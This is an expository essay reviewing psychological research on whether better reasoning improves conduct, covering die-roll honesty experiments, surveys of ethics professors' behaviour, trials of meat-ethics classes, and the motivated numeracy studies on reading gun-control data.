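*Clever Enough to Tell the Truth* (Ruffle and Tobol, 2016) reports that Hartshorne and May's best estimate of the correlation between intelligence and deception, on all their tests combined, was −0.5 to −0.6. Their classroom tests left it unclear whether bright children were more honest or just had less need to cheat. A die roll provides a fairer test because intelligence does not affect the number rolled.

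In a typical lying task, people privately roll a die and report the number, earning more for higher numbers. The experimenter cannot tell whether any particular person lied, but can estimate how many people did. If 600 people roll a fair die, about 100 should get a six. If 200 report one, about 100 of them are probably lying. About 500 people did not roll a six, so roughly one in five of them falsely claimed one. This estimate misses people who lied without claiming a six, such as someone who rolled a one and reported a four. Researchers can pick up those lies from the average report, which should be about 3.5 if everyone is honest.

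Ruffle and Tobol had 427 Israeli soldiers in their first year of service roll a die in private at their bases and report the result. Each point reported earned a soldier half an hour's early release on Thursday afternoon. Soldiers who had scored below 52 on the army's entrance assessment reported 4.21 on average, which gave them about 20 minutes more leave than honest reports would have. Those who had scored 52 or more averaged 3.5, as expected from honest reports.

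The high scorers gained nothing as a group, since their average report was not above 3.5. They reported fewer sixes than expected, which could mean that some lied by claiming fours and fives to avoid suspicion, but those lies would still have pushed the average above 3.5.

The entrance score is an awkward measure of reasoning ability, however, because it partly measured honesty. For men, half of it came from computerized tests, some of which checked whether the men answered consistently. A third came from an interview in which the interviewer looked for signs of lying, and the rest came from their schooling, including absences and disciplinary trouble. A score of 52 also made a soldier eligible for officer training, so the high scorers may have been more careful about their reputations.

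Ruffle and Tobol therefore repeated the experiment with 156 civilians at a shopping mall in Jerusalem, who earned 10 shekels (under $3) per point and had no commanding officer to impress. This time participants also took a short version of Raven's matrices and answered three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Of those who got none of the puzzles right, 41.5 per cent reported rolling a six. The figure was 18.4 per cent for people with one right answer, 17.5 per cent for two and 7.7 per cent for three. If everyone were honest, about 16.7 per cent would report a six. Scores on the matrices showed a similar pattern, but how honest people said they were did not predict what they reported.

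This is some of the best evidence that people who reason better are more honest when everyone can gain equally by lying. However, the sample was small, and the better reasoners may have been richer and cared less about a few dollars. Ruffle and Tobol also cite a 2013 experiment by Toke Fosgaard and colleagues in which people who did better on the same kind of puzzle were more likely to cheat. That experiment partly studied whether people realized they could cheat, and reflective people may notice an opportunity sooner. This would matter less with a die, where the opportunity is obvious.

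### Whether people lie more when they have less time to think

As with cooperation, psychologists disagree about whether people are honest by default. Making up a lie takes effort, so people with no time to think might tell the truth. But resisting an easy gain also takes effort, so they might lie to get the money.

*Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty* (Köbis, Verschuere and colleagues, 2019) pooled 73 experiments in which 12,711 participants could gain by lying. The effect of promoting intuition seemed to depend on who lost out. When the loss fell on something abstract, such as the research budget, the odds of lying were 46 per cent higher in the intuitive condition. If 30 per cent of people would normally lie, about 38 per cent would lie at those higher odds. When a particular person lost money, promoting intuition made no significant difference.

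Köbis and colleagues suggest that when there is an identifiable victim, the impulse to take the money and the impulse to avoid hurting someone cancel out. This is plausible but not well established. Only 16 of the experiments had an identifiable victim, and the difference between experiments with and without one was just short of statistical significance.

Also, only 14 of the 73 experiments behind this finding used a deadline to put people under time pressure, while 30 tired people out beforehand, for example with a demanding task or sleep deprivation. Tired people may lie because they are irritable or feel that the experimenter owes them something, rather than because they have stopped reasoning.

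The wider research on dishonesty has serious problems too. In *The truth about lies*, Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig (2019) found substantial evidence of publication bias for almost every measure of dishonesty they examined. They also found that about as many people lie in die-roll tasks as when reporting how many puzzles they solved, but that the liars in die-roll tasks exaggerate much more. Since 2021, journals have retracted several prominent papers on dishonesty amid allegations of fabricated data. Meta-analyses from 2019 could not have accounted for these retractions.

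Whether people can gain from lying also matters. Capraro reports that several studies found honesty to be intuitive when lying brings no reward. People may therefore need to think both to tell a lie that gains them nothing and to resist one that would benefit them.

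## Ethics professors and ethics students

In laboratory experiments, giving people a few extra seconds to think hardly changes how they behave. Philosophers who specialize in ethics spend decades thinking about right and wrong. If enough moral reasoning improves conduct, they should behave better than their colleagues.

In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), the American philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared 198 ethicists with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments. The study covered eight behaviors: paying dues to an academic society, voting, keeping in touch with one's mother, eating meat, donating organs and blood, answering students' emails, giving to charity, and answering the survey honestly. The ethicists did not behave significantly better than both other groups on any of the eight.

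### What the professors said and what they did

*The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2011), an earlier manuscript of the same study, describes a questionnaire sent to 980 professors at universities in five US states. The 58 per cent who replied rated acts such as regularly donating blood on a nine-point scale from very bad to very good, then reported their own behaviour.

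The researchers could check some of the behaviour using state voting records and the membership list of the American Philosophical Association. They had also sent each professor up to three emails that appeared to come from students, asking about things like office hours. They counted an answer as suspicious if, for example, a professor claimed to reply to every student's email but had ignored one of the researchers' emails. The table shows the results for everything except meat and charity. A dash means the researchers had no comparable figure.

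| Measure | Source | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes per year | State records | 1.09 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Replies to the three emails | Observed | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Belonged to the philosophers' association | Membership list | 67% | 69% | – |
| Gave at least one suspicious answer | Cross-checks | 56% | 56% | – |
| Had not spoken to their mother for over 30 days | Self-report | 10% | 11% | 8% |
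| Had agreed to be an organ donor | Self-report | 68% | 65% | 69% |
| Had given blood in 2008 or 2009, if eligible | Self-report | 13% | 14% | 10% |

Cross-checks showed that professors reported their voting accurately, and if anything remembered fewer elections than they had voted in. Their reports about email were much less accurate. Of 122 professors who said they answered every student's email and who had received all three messages, only 31 per cent had answered all three. Some explained later that they had been thinking of students whose names they recognized.

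### Meat and charity

Eating meat and giving to charity are the best topics for comparing principles with conduct, because ethicists write about both and anyone who accepts the arguments knows how to act on them. The averages for charity are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very large answers.

| Opinion or behaviour | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
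| Rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Had eaten it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Said they ate it at no meals in a typical week | 27% | 20% | 13% |
| Did not think the typical professor should give to charity | 9% | 24% | 25% |
| Average share of income they thought a professor should give, leaving out zeros | 5.9% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Average share they said they gave in 2008, leaving out zeros | 3.7% | 2.6% | 3.6% |

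Ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to condemn eating meat, but only slightly less likely to say they had eaten it the previous evening, and that difference could have been due to chance. The professors' answers about the previous evening are probably more reliable than their answers about a typical week. Of those who said they ate meat once a week, 21 per cent said they had eaten it the previous evening, but the figure should have been at most 14 per cent if their weekly answers were accurate.

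The ethicists were no more inconsistent about eating meat than other professors. Of the ethicists who condemned it, 27 per cent had eaten it the evening before, compared with 52 per cent of those who did not condemn it. Among professors outside philosophy, the figures were 23 and 51 per cent. If 60 per cent of those professors had condemned eating meat, the same share as among the ethicists, and these rates had stayed the same, about 34 per cent would have eaten it the evening before, close to the ethicists' 37 per cent. In both groups, those who condemned eating meat were less likely to have eaten it, but about a quarter still had.

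The evidence on charity is contradictory. Ethicists recommended giving the most, but reported giving about as much as professors outside philosophy. The other philosophers reported giving the least. However, Schwitzgebel and Rust had offered half of the professors a $10 donation to charity for each completed questionnaire. The offer raised the response rate from 59 to 67 per cent among the other philosophers but made no difference among the ethicists. Ten dollars is a weak test of generosity, and people may exaggerate what they give, so neither result shows whether ethicists or other philosophers were more charitable.

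Across all the measures, ethicists' conduct matched their opinions about as closely as the other two groups' did. Ethicists' views on how much a professor should give to charity correlated at 0.33 with what they said they gave, compared with 0.62 for professors outside philosophy. For voting, the correlation was higher among ethicists (0.36) than among professors outside philosophy (0.01).

### Missing books, colleagues' ratings and a replication

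Schwitzgebel had earlier studied fairly obscure philosophy books, which mainly specialists would borrow, in 32 academic libraries. In *The Behavior of Ethicists*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) report that 66 of the 778 ethics books that were off the shelf were missing or more than a year overdue (8.5 per cent), compared with 52 of 910 other philosophy books (5.7 per cent). At the rate for the other books, about 44 ethics books would have been missing or that overdue.

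Nobody knows who took the books, and some of the borrowers were probably students. The result could also be a fluke. Schwitzgebel and Rust eventually compared ethicists with other philosophers on 17 measures, and with that many, about one should reach the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance.

They also asked philosophers at a 2007 conference to rate their colleagues. To stop people from picking a favourite, they told each person to rate the ethicist in their department whose name came next after their own alphabetically, and then a specialist in metaphysics or the theory of knowledge chosen the same way. Of 125 respondents, 55 rated the ethicist as morally better, 37 as worse and 33 as the same. The ethicists' small lead came mainly from respondents who worked on ethics themselves. The other philosophers split about evenly.

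Other measures came from behaviour at conferences. Audiences at ethics talks chatted and left cups behind about as often as audiences at other talks. Participants were supposed to pay a registration fee, but nobody enforced it. Among those in ethics sessions, 74 per cent paid, compared with 76 per cent of those in other sessions. People at talks on environmental ethics left less rubbish, but there were only 67 of them.

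When Schwitzgebel and Rust combined the 17 measures, ethicists had done the less ethical thing in 20.8 per cent of observations and other philosophers in 21.1 per cent. The true difference probably lies between ethicists doing so 1.5 percentage points less often and 0.8 points more often, which rules out a large general advantage. Ethicists could still behave better in some areas and worse in others, with the differences cancelling out in the average. The average also depends on which acts the researchers could count, and they could not count how often professors spoke gently to their children or stood up to a bullying dean.

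Two researchers outside this group later surveyed 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Ethicists again behaved no better than other professors on the great majority of issues. Unlike in the American survey, they did not have stricter opinions in general, and on some issues they were more lenient. Also unlike in the American survey, they reported eating less meat than other professors, in line with their stricter views about it. About 30 per cent of the German-speaking ethicists said they ate no meat from mammals, much the same as in the American survey. All the German-speaking groups ate less meat than their American counterparts, and this gap was larger than the one between ethicists and their colleagues, so where and when professors lived seems to have mattered more than whether they studied ethics.

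### Why ethicists might behave like everyone else

Haidt thinks people mostly reason to defend judgments they have already made, and he cites these findings as support. If people who make a career of moral reasoning do not behave better, it is hard to see why reasoning would make anyone else behave better. He has also suggested that such expertise might make people behave worse by making them better at excusing themselves.

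Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, agree that the results fit Haidt's view. They add evidence from another study, in which researchers covertly influenced people's judgments about moral puzzles, and philosophers with doctorates in ethics seemed especially prone to adopt principles that justified those judgments. But Rust and Schwitzgebel argue that the results also fit several other explanations, and that an extreme version of Haidt's view is implausible. In an earlier draft, *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Rationalist Delusion* (2013), they give the example of a student who concludes at college that there is nothing wrong with homosexuality, and whose intuitions and behaviour gradually change to match. They also argue that intuitions can respond to good reasons, even when the person cannot state those reasons.

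The survey partly tests the idea that ethicists mainly rationalize what they already do. If they do, their opinions should match their conduct unusually well. Schwitzgebel and Rust found this pattern for voting. Ethicists voted no more than others, but those who voted often were more likely to think that voting was important. The evidence on meat and charity fits the idea much less well. Someone trying to justify eating meat, for example, would be unlikely to adopt a principle that condemns it.

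Social comparison explains that pattern better. Schwitzgebel (2019), in *Aiming for Moral Mediocrity*, argues that most people aim to be about as good as their peers, not to meet a fixed standard. Suppose an ethicist who eats meat, as her colleagues do, becomes convinced that it is wrong. She is still about as good as they are, so if that was all she was aiming for, her new opinion gives her no reason to change what she eats.

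This account is plausible, but the surveys of professors do not test it directly. Both it and the theory that reasoning has no effect on anyone predict that ethicists will behave like their colleagues. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to change what people believe about their peers and see whether their own conduct changes.

Rust and Schwitzgebel also consider that reasoning may have strong effects that cancel out. A professor who would rather stay home on election day might reflect, decide she has no good excuse, and vote. She might also reason that keeping a library book harms nobody, and keep one she would otherwise have returned. If so, reflection should improve conduct where common opinion is too lenient, as it may be about eating meat, and worsen it where common opinion is right but temptation is strong. The missing library books fit this prediction but are weak evidence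 for it.

If reasoning made some ethicists much better and others much worse, ethicists' behavior should vary more than that of other professors. Schwitzgebel and Rust gave each professor a point for each of seven good acts, such as giving blood or answering at least half of the emails. The averages were 4.4 for ethicists, 4.3 for other philosophers and 4.5 for professors outside philosophy, and the scores were about equally spread out in all three groups. The similar spread counts against such a split among ethicists. Reasoning could still have good and bad effects that cancel out within each person, though it would be a coincidence if they did so almost exactly.

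Another possibility is that moral reasoning improves conduct only on the questions someone studies. A professor who writes about famine relief may donate more to it without becoming better at answering email. Audiences at environmental ethics talks were tidier, which fits this explanation, though people who dislike litter may also be more likely to take up environmental ethics.

### What comparing professors cannot show

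These professors chose their own subjects, so ethicists may have differed from the others before they studied ethics. Rust and Schwitzgebel suggest that some people may be drawn to ethics because they lack the strong moral feelings that guide others, and have to work out by argument what most people sense without effort. Their reasoning might then raise their conduct from below average to average, much as tablets can bring high blood pressure down to average. Nobody has shown that ethicists start out this way, but a comparison of established professors cannot rule it out.

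It is also unclear whether ethicists think more than other people about the acts that the researchers measured, such as phoning one's mother. Some spend their careers on whether moral truths exist, a question that has little to do with such acts. The survey found no sign that ethicists who worked on practical questions behaved better than those who worked on abstract ones, but these groups were too small to reveal a modest difference.

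The study also doesn't test general reasoning ability. A chemist and an ethicist have both passed many years of exams and learned to find mistakes in arguments. The ethicist probably has more practice with moral arguments, but the two are likely to be much closer in intelligence than two randomly chosen adults. Their similar behavior is therefore compatible with the Swedish finding that men with very low intelligence scores have far more violent convictions than men with high ones. The study suggests only that specializing in ethics makes little difference to everyday conduct among people who already reason well.

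### Students assigned to arguments about meat

To find out whether moral argument changes conduct, researchers need to decide who hears it. Few had tried this with ethics classes when Schwitzgebel (2013) reviewed the evidence in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* He found only two laboratory studies of honesty and two economics studies of donations to student charities. They suggested no overall effect, but he thought there was too little research to draw a conclusion.

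Schwitzgebel then worked with the philosophers Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer. Singer is well known for his arguments against eating meat, and he and Cokelet expected students who studied those arguments to buy less meat. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change, because such arguments had seemed to make little difference to professors.

*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) reports a study of 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. The students met each week in small discussion groups. For one week, about half of the groups studied the ethics of eating meat. They read a ten-page article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that people's enjoyment of meat does not justify the suffering of animals on factory farms. They then discussed it for 50 minutes, and could also watch an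 11-minute film that included scenes from factory farms. The other groups read an article in which Singer argues that people should give to charity instead of buying luxuries.

Many students paid for food with their university cards. The researchers obtained 13,642 receipts from 495 of the students, with codes in place of names. The students did not know that anybody was studying their purchases, so they had no reason to choose food to please the researchers. The table shows the percentage of purchases that contained meat. The researchers looked separately at purchases of at least $4.99, because most cheaper ones were snacks and drinks.

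| Purchases | Meat lesson, before | Meat lesson, after | Charity lesson, before | Charity lesson, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4.99 or more | 52% | 45% | 52% | 52% |
| All | 28% | 25% | 28% | 29% |

Schwitzgebel's prediction was wrong. Changes in the menu or the weather are unlikely to explain the fall in meat purchases, because they should have affected the charity groups too. Only one student seems to have switched from buying meat to buying none, so the fall came mostly from many students buying somewhat less.

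The effect showed no sign of fading. In the first two weeks after the lesson, 47 per cent of the larger purchases contained meat, slightly more than the 45 per cent for the whole period. Schwitzgebel and colleagues estimate that the change lasted at least several weeks, but the receipts ended in December, so what happened after that is unknown.

In another test in the same study, the researchers gave each student a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant with a good choice of vegan food. Ten per cent of the students who used it bought a meal without meat or fish, whichever lesson they had attended. Only a third of the students used their vouchers, too few to rule out a difference of several percentage points between the groups.

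The receipts covered a minority of students and only some campus restaurants, and many of the purchases without meat were drinks and snacks. Some students may have replaced a chicken sandwich with crisps and eaten meat at home. The researchers also could not assign every student strictly at random for practical reasons, and the teachers chose which topic to teach.

### Later trials on food

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer ran a second study in the autumn of 2019, reported in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023). All 730 students read Rachels's article and discussed it, and about half also watched the film in class. This time the researchers compared them with students who were not taking any of the courses, and registered their main predictions and tests in advance.

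Among the philosophy students, meat fell from 30 to 23 per cent of purchases, and from 51 to 42 per cent of purchases of at least $4.99. Both figures hardly changed in the comparison group. Only 113 of the philosophy students had usable receipts, far fewer than planned, so the size of the fall is uncertain. The researchers had hoped to follow students for a year or more, but closures during the COVID-19 pandemic prevented this.

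Andrew Jalil and colleagues had tried something similar with 215 economics students at Occidental College. Half of the classes spent about 55 minutes on how meat production affects the climate and on the health benefits of eating less meat. The other half learned about economic inequality. According to Schwitzgebel and colleagues, meat fell from about 58 to 54 per cent of the first group's purchases, then returned to about its original level by the end of the academic year. The students may have bought less meat for their health as much as for the climate. Still, in each of three trials where students heard reasons to eat less meat, they bought less of it, at least for a while.

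All three took place in southern California, where many students may already have been thinking about eating less meat. The results also may not generalize to other topics. After the charity lesson, students who had read Singer's article were no more likely than the others to say that spending a lot on luxuries was wrong, and they were less willing to say they would avoid it. They may have resented the argument or realized how much Singer was asking of them, since his examples of luxuries include restaurant meals. The researchers did not track their donations. It is easier to skip a burger at lunch than to give away hundreds of dollars, so an argument that changes what people order may not change how much they give.

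### Argument, discussion or the teacher's example

A class on ethics involves more than argument. Students may be upset by what they learn about factory farms, or notice that people they like have stopped eating meat. In the first study, every teacher who led a group on meat was a vegetarian. Students' opinions varied a lot between teachers. Among one teacher's students, 27 per cent agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 59 per cent of another's.

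Some teachers in the second study ate meat. The share of their students' purchases containing meat fell from 28 to 23 per cent, compared with a fall from 30 to 23 per cent for students of vegetarians. The teacher's example was therefore probably not the main cause of the decline, although the study was too small to rule out a modest influence. The example may have affected students' willingness to make a pledge. At the end of the class, teachers invited students to pledge anonymously to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. The pledge was taken by 31 per cent of students whose teachers had said they were vegetarian and 20 per cent of those whose teachers had said they were not.

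Classmates may have mattered more. Pledge rates ranged from 1 of 19 students in one group to 11 of 14 in another. In one class, a student stood up and announced that they would pledge, and others seemed to follow.

The proportion of students who thought eating factory-farmed meat was unethical rose whether or not they saw the film, from 35 to 51 per cent with it and from 37 to 56 per cent without it. The film may have had more effect on what they bought. Meat fell from 30 to 21 per cent of purchases among students who saw the film and from 30 to 25 per cent among those who did not. The fall among those who did not see it was only just statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers counted only purchases of at least $4.99. The evidence that reading and discussion alone change what students buy is therefore fairly weak.

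Every student in the meat groups at Riverside had both the argument and the discussion, so none of these trials tested their effects separately. Researchers could do so by giving some students only the article and others a discussion of factory farming without any argument that eating meat is wrong.

If the argument worked by convincing people, those who accepted its conclusion should have bought much less meat. In the first study, agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical correlated at only −0.13 with the share of a student's later purchases that contained meat. Schwitzgebel and colleagues see this as a sign that a change of belief may not be the only reason students bought less meat. Some may have already thought that eating meat was wrong and only now made a plan to avoid it, while others may have found meat less appetizing. But the correlation is low partly because diet was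 poorly measured. The researchers had, on average, fewer than six larger purchases per student after the lesson, which is too few to measure a person's diet well. The true link between opinion and diet is probably stronger.

Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that one class could affect students, even though a career in ethics apparently has little effect on professors' behavior, because students learn about their peers as well as about animals. A student who finds that half the class has doubts about eating meat may revise her idea of what is normal. A professor already knows what her colleagues eat, so she may have less reason to revise hers.

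The philosopher Eddy Nahmias has suggested instead that professors had already changed as undergraduates, when they first met these arguments. If he is right, philosophers of all kinds should differ from other professors, since most of them have studied some ethics. The American survey gives this some support. Of the two groups of philosophers combined, 35 per cent had eaten meat the evening before, compared with 45 per cent of other professors. Sex cannot explain the gap, because women in the survey ate much less meat than men and a smaller share of the philosophers were women. But philosophers may eat less meat for reasons other than having studied ethics, and nobody predicted the difference, so it needs testing on new data.

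## Numerate people and unwelcome data on gun control

If Haidt is right that people mostly reason to defend what they already feel, those who reason well may be the hardest to convince of what they don't want to believe. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and three colleagues tested a version of this idea on Americans. They showed participants a small table of numbers that either suited their politics or did not, and checked whether the participants read it correctly.

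Kahan, Peters and colleagues tested 1,111 adults in the spring of 2013, circulated the results that September, and published them in 2017 as *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*. Other researchers have since given the study's data table to thousands of people and to language models. These experiments measure how accurately people read data when their group has a stake in the answer. They do not measure ethical conduct, because participants could not cheat or help anyone.

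### A table that misleads at first glance

In one version, participants read that researchers had given some patients a new cream for skin rashes and left others untreated. Two weeks later, the researchers counted how many in each group had got better or worse. Participants saw only the four counts. The last column of this table adds the percentages they needed to work out.

| Patients | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who got better |
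|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants had to decide whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or to get worse than people who did not. The right answer is that they were more likely to get worse.

Most people take one of two shortcuts. Some compare 223 with 75 and conclude that the cream works, forgetting that rashes often clear up without treatment. Others compare 223 with 107, forgetting that more than twice as many patients used the cream as didn't. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts give the wrong answer.

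Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped. In this version, 25 per cent of the patients who used the cream got better, compared with 16 per cent of the untreated patients. The cream therefore seemed to help, but participants who used either shortcut would conclude that it did harm.

The remaining participants read about a city government that was considering a ban on carrying concealed handguns in public. The rows of their table stood for cities with and without such a ban, and the columns for cities where crime had fallen or risen. When 223 was in the column for falling crime, the right answer was that crime was more likely to rise in cities with a ban. Swapping the headings reversed the right answer. Each participant saw only one of the four versions.

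The question was about what had happened in the cities in the table, so a participant who thought the research was poor, or that the ban had not caused the change in crime, could still give the right answer.

Participants also answered nine questions that measured their numeracy, which Kahan and colleagues define as both skill with numbers and the disposition to use them carefully. Three of the questions were puzzles with tempting wrong answers, like the ones Ruffle and Tobol gave to shoppers in Jerusalem. The average score was 3.7. The researchers measured participants' political outlook by combining their party allegiance with how liberal or conservative they said they were.

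### Two explanations for political disagreement

Kahan and colleagues asked why Americans disagree about factual questions, such as whether gun bans reduce crime, when evidence is easy to find. One explanation, which they call the science comprehension thesis, is that many people cannot follow the evidence and rely on vivid impressions instead. If so, partisans who are good with numbers should disagree less about what a table of data shows.

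The rival explanation, the identity-protective cognition thesis, holds that people reason in ways that protect their standing in groups they depend on. Suppose a shopkeeper in a conservative town concludes that gun bans work. Her opinion will not change the crime rate, and she loses almost nothing if it is wrong, but she may lose friends and customers for holding it. Kahan and colleagues argue that it is therefore rational for her to believe what her neighbours believe, even though a country of people who reason like this will struggle to agree on the facts. They think few questions divide people this way. Americans do not split along party lines over whether antibiotics work, for example.

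On this view, numeracy should make partisans disagree more. If two liberals look at the version in which crime was more likely to fall in cities with a ban, the numbers at first seem to show the opposite. Both dislike that answer and have a reason to look again, but only the one who is good with numbers is likely to find the comparison that reverses it. In the version in which crime was more likely to rise, the ban seems at first to work, so both stop there and get it wrong, although the numerate one could have worked out the right answer.

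### What numerate partisans did

The task was hard. Across all four versions, 59 per cent of participants gave the wrong answer, more than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Even among roughly the top tenth in numeracy, 75 per cent were right about the skin cream and only 57 per cent about guns.

Politics made no meaningful difference to how people read the skin cream table. With the gun table, partisans were more often right when the correct answer suited their side. This gap was 25 percentage points among people who had answered three of the nine numeracy questions correctly, and 45 points among those who had answered seven correctly.

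The working paper shows where the extra 20 points came from. The table gives Kahan and colleagues' estimates of how much more likely partisans with seven correct answers were to read the gun data correctly than partisans with three.

| Partisans | When the right answer suited their side | When it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | 32 points | 11 points |
| Conservative Republicans | 21 points | 3 points |

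Numerate partisans were therefore no worse than others at reading unwelcome data, and the gap widened because they were much better at reading welcome data. Kahan and colleagues took this as evidence that people use their ability selectively, and as support for the identity-protective thesis. They also argued that participants had not picked their party's answer without looking at the numbers. If participants had done so, the less numerate partisans would have been right as often as the more numerate ones when the correct answer suited them.

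The estimates are imprecise. The 20-point increase had a margin of error of 16 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 36. About half of the participants saw a gun table, and only about one in ten of those scored seven or more for numeracy. That leaves roughly 55 people, or about 14 for each combination of political side and version of the table. The 45-point gap therefore depends heavily on the statistical model the researchers used to fit a trend to everyone's answers.

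### Attempts to repeat the result

An early attempt to repeat the experiment led to a public argument. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, gave 76 students at Brown University a series of tables and graphs on political and neutral topics. The students read data more accurately when it suited their views, but the gap was about as large among the more numerate (25 points) as among the less numerate (26 points). Ballarini and Sloman wrote that they had failed to replicate the motivated numeracy effect.

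Kahan objected that Ballarini and Sloman's study could not have detected the effect. The main analysis covered only 55 students, nearly all of them liberals, and their numeracy varied too little. The statistician Andrew Gelman published the emails that followed. Ballarini agreed that "replication" had been the wrong word. Sloman accepted that they could have recruited more people and more conservatives, but he stood by the report and said the work had left him with less faith in the effect. Gelman agreed with Kahan about the wording and thought the new results might be too noisy to learn much from.

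Kahan was right about that study. Sloman pointed out that each student had solved several problems, but this does little to make up for having so few students. The sample also included hardly any Republicans, so it cannot show how Republicans read unwelcome data. Kahan and Peters also repeated their own experiment with 1,596 participants and found the effect again.

His objection works less well against later studies, although some of them had their own flaws. In *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) replaced the gun ban with a strict immigration policy meant to reduce radicalization. They had planned to recruit 1,600 people but recruited 746, most of them British. Unlike Kahan and colleagues, they asked participants to research the topic online before seeing the table. People's values affected how they read the table,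 but the researchers found no evidence that the more numerate were more polarized.

*A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), by Emil Persson and colleagues, had 3,000 participants. Researchers who preregister a study commit to their analysis in advance, so they cannot try several and report the one they like best. Persson and colleagues did not find that numeracy generally widened the gap between political sides.

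Kahan and Peters also objected that many replications used easily recruited volunteers instead of a sample that represented Americans. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) set out to answer this objection in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. They used a panel chosen at random from American households, which one of the original researchers agreed beforehand was representative enough. Their 2,355 participants saw the original numbers presented as data on gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

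People were 9 points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. More numerate people were more accurate, and numeracy helped by almost exactly the same amount whether the answer was welcome or not. On gun control alone, the pattern was, if anything, the reverse of the original. The gap in accuracy between welcome and unwelcome answers was 19 points among less numerate people and 2 points among more numerate people. But fewer than 500 people saw that topic, and the difference between the two groups could have been due to chance.

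Stagnaro and colleagues also counted earlier attempts by independent teams to find the effect. One, in Australia, had found it, six had not, and three had mixed results. Connor and colleagues had earlier listed four successes, including the one by Kahan and Peters. The two lists may differ because some researchers count a study as a success if people misread unwelcome data, while others also require the misreading to be worse among numerate people.

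*Motivated reasoning about climate change* (2024) slightly qualifies these findings. It separates the overall size of people's errors from how far the errors lean towards their existing views. People with higher numeracy made smaller errors. The study found no clear effect of numeracy on how far the errors leaned, but could not rule one out.

Numeracy probably does not make partisans much more biased, at least on tasks like this one. There is considerably stronger evidence that partisans interpret welcome data more accurately than unwelcome data. This gap appeared in the representative American sample and in several smaller studies, whether or not people were good with numbers.

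### Loyalty or prior belief

The gap may come from prior beliefs rather than party loyalty. People in different parties usually also disagree about the facts, and it can be reasonable to trust a result less when it conflicts with what one already has reason to believe.

Suppose a woman is 90 per cent sure that gun bans reduce crime, and she reads a study that found the opposite. If this finding would be four times as likely if bans increased crime as if they reduced it, her odds that bans reduce crime should fall from 9:1 to 9:4, which makes her about 69 per cent sure. A man who was only 10 per cent sure should drop to about 3 per cent. They still disagree after reading the same study, though neither has reasoned badly or defended a group.

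This explains why two people might believe different things after reading a study, but participants only had to report which result the numbers supported. Prior beliefs could still affect those reports by changing how carefully people check. A bookkeeper who re-adds a column only when the total surprises her will miss more errors that match her expectations, even if she has no stake in the result. If participants did the same, they would stop at the first glance when it gave the expected answer and look harder when it did not, which is the same pattern Kahan attributes to loyalty.

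*Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) argues that experiments like Kahan's often cannot separate these explanations. Swapping the column headings changes whether the result threatens a participant's side, but it also changes other things that affect reasoning, including, for most participants, whether the result fits what they already believed. *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning* (2020), by the same researchers, considers whether people who score higher on reasoning tests simply give more weight to their prior beliefs.

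Participants' expectations may have affected their answers in the original experiment. Those with average politics and average numeracy were 26 percentage points more likely to be right when the data showed crime rising under the ban than when it showed crime falling. Kahan and colleagues had not predicted this, and suggested that many people of all political views expected gun bans to be ineffective.

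*COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022) provides a clearer example. In October 2020, the researchers gave 1,500 Americans tables about face masks, lockdowns, vaccines and the drug hydroxychloroquine. Democrats and Republicans interpreted them about equally well, and numeracy did not create a gap between them. Another table, on a non-political question, compared how often patients with COVID-19 and patients with flu had a dry cough. Across both versions of this table, 86 per cent of people concluded that the cough was more common with COVID-19, although the data in one version supported the opposite. They seem to have answered from what they had heard about the disease.

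Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, also found that prior beliefs mattered more than party. They asked 1,000 online workers what they thought about gun control or the skin cream before showing them the data. Political identity did not produce the motivated numeracy effect. But more numerate participants read the data better when it agreed with their stated beliefs and worse when it did not, even when the data was about the cream.

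This result is hard to trust. Participants were right about the skin cream 37 per cent of the time when the data agreed with their opinion and 61 per cent when it did not, which is the opposite of what either explanation predicts. Overall they were right half the time, no better than guessing. Some may have been clicking through the survey without reading it. It is also unclear what it means to have a prior opinion about an imaginary skin cream.

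The best evidence that party matters separately from prior beliefs comes from Stagnaro and colleagues, who also asked people about those beliefs. When they adjusted for the answers, the effect of party fell only from 9 points to 8. Agreement with a prior belief had a separate effect of 6 points, and numeracy strengthened neither effect. However, a few survey questions measure belief only roughly, so some of the 8 points could still reflect differences in belief that the questions missed.

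Kahan raises the opposite problem in a passage that Maguire and colleagues quote. He argues that a partisan's loyalty shapes both her prior beliefs and how she treats new evidence. If so, adjusting for prior beliefs removes part of loyalty's effect, and the true effect is larger than 8 points.

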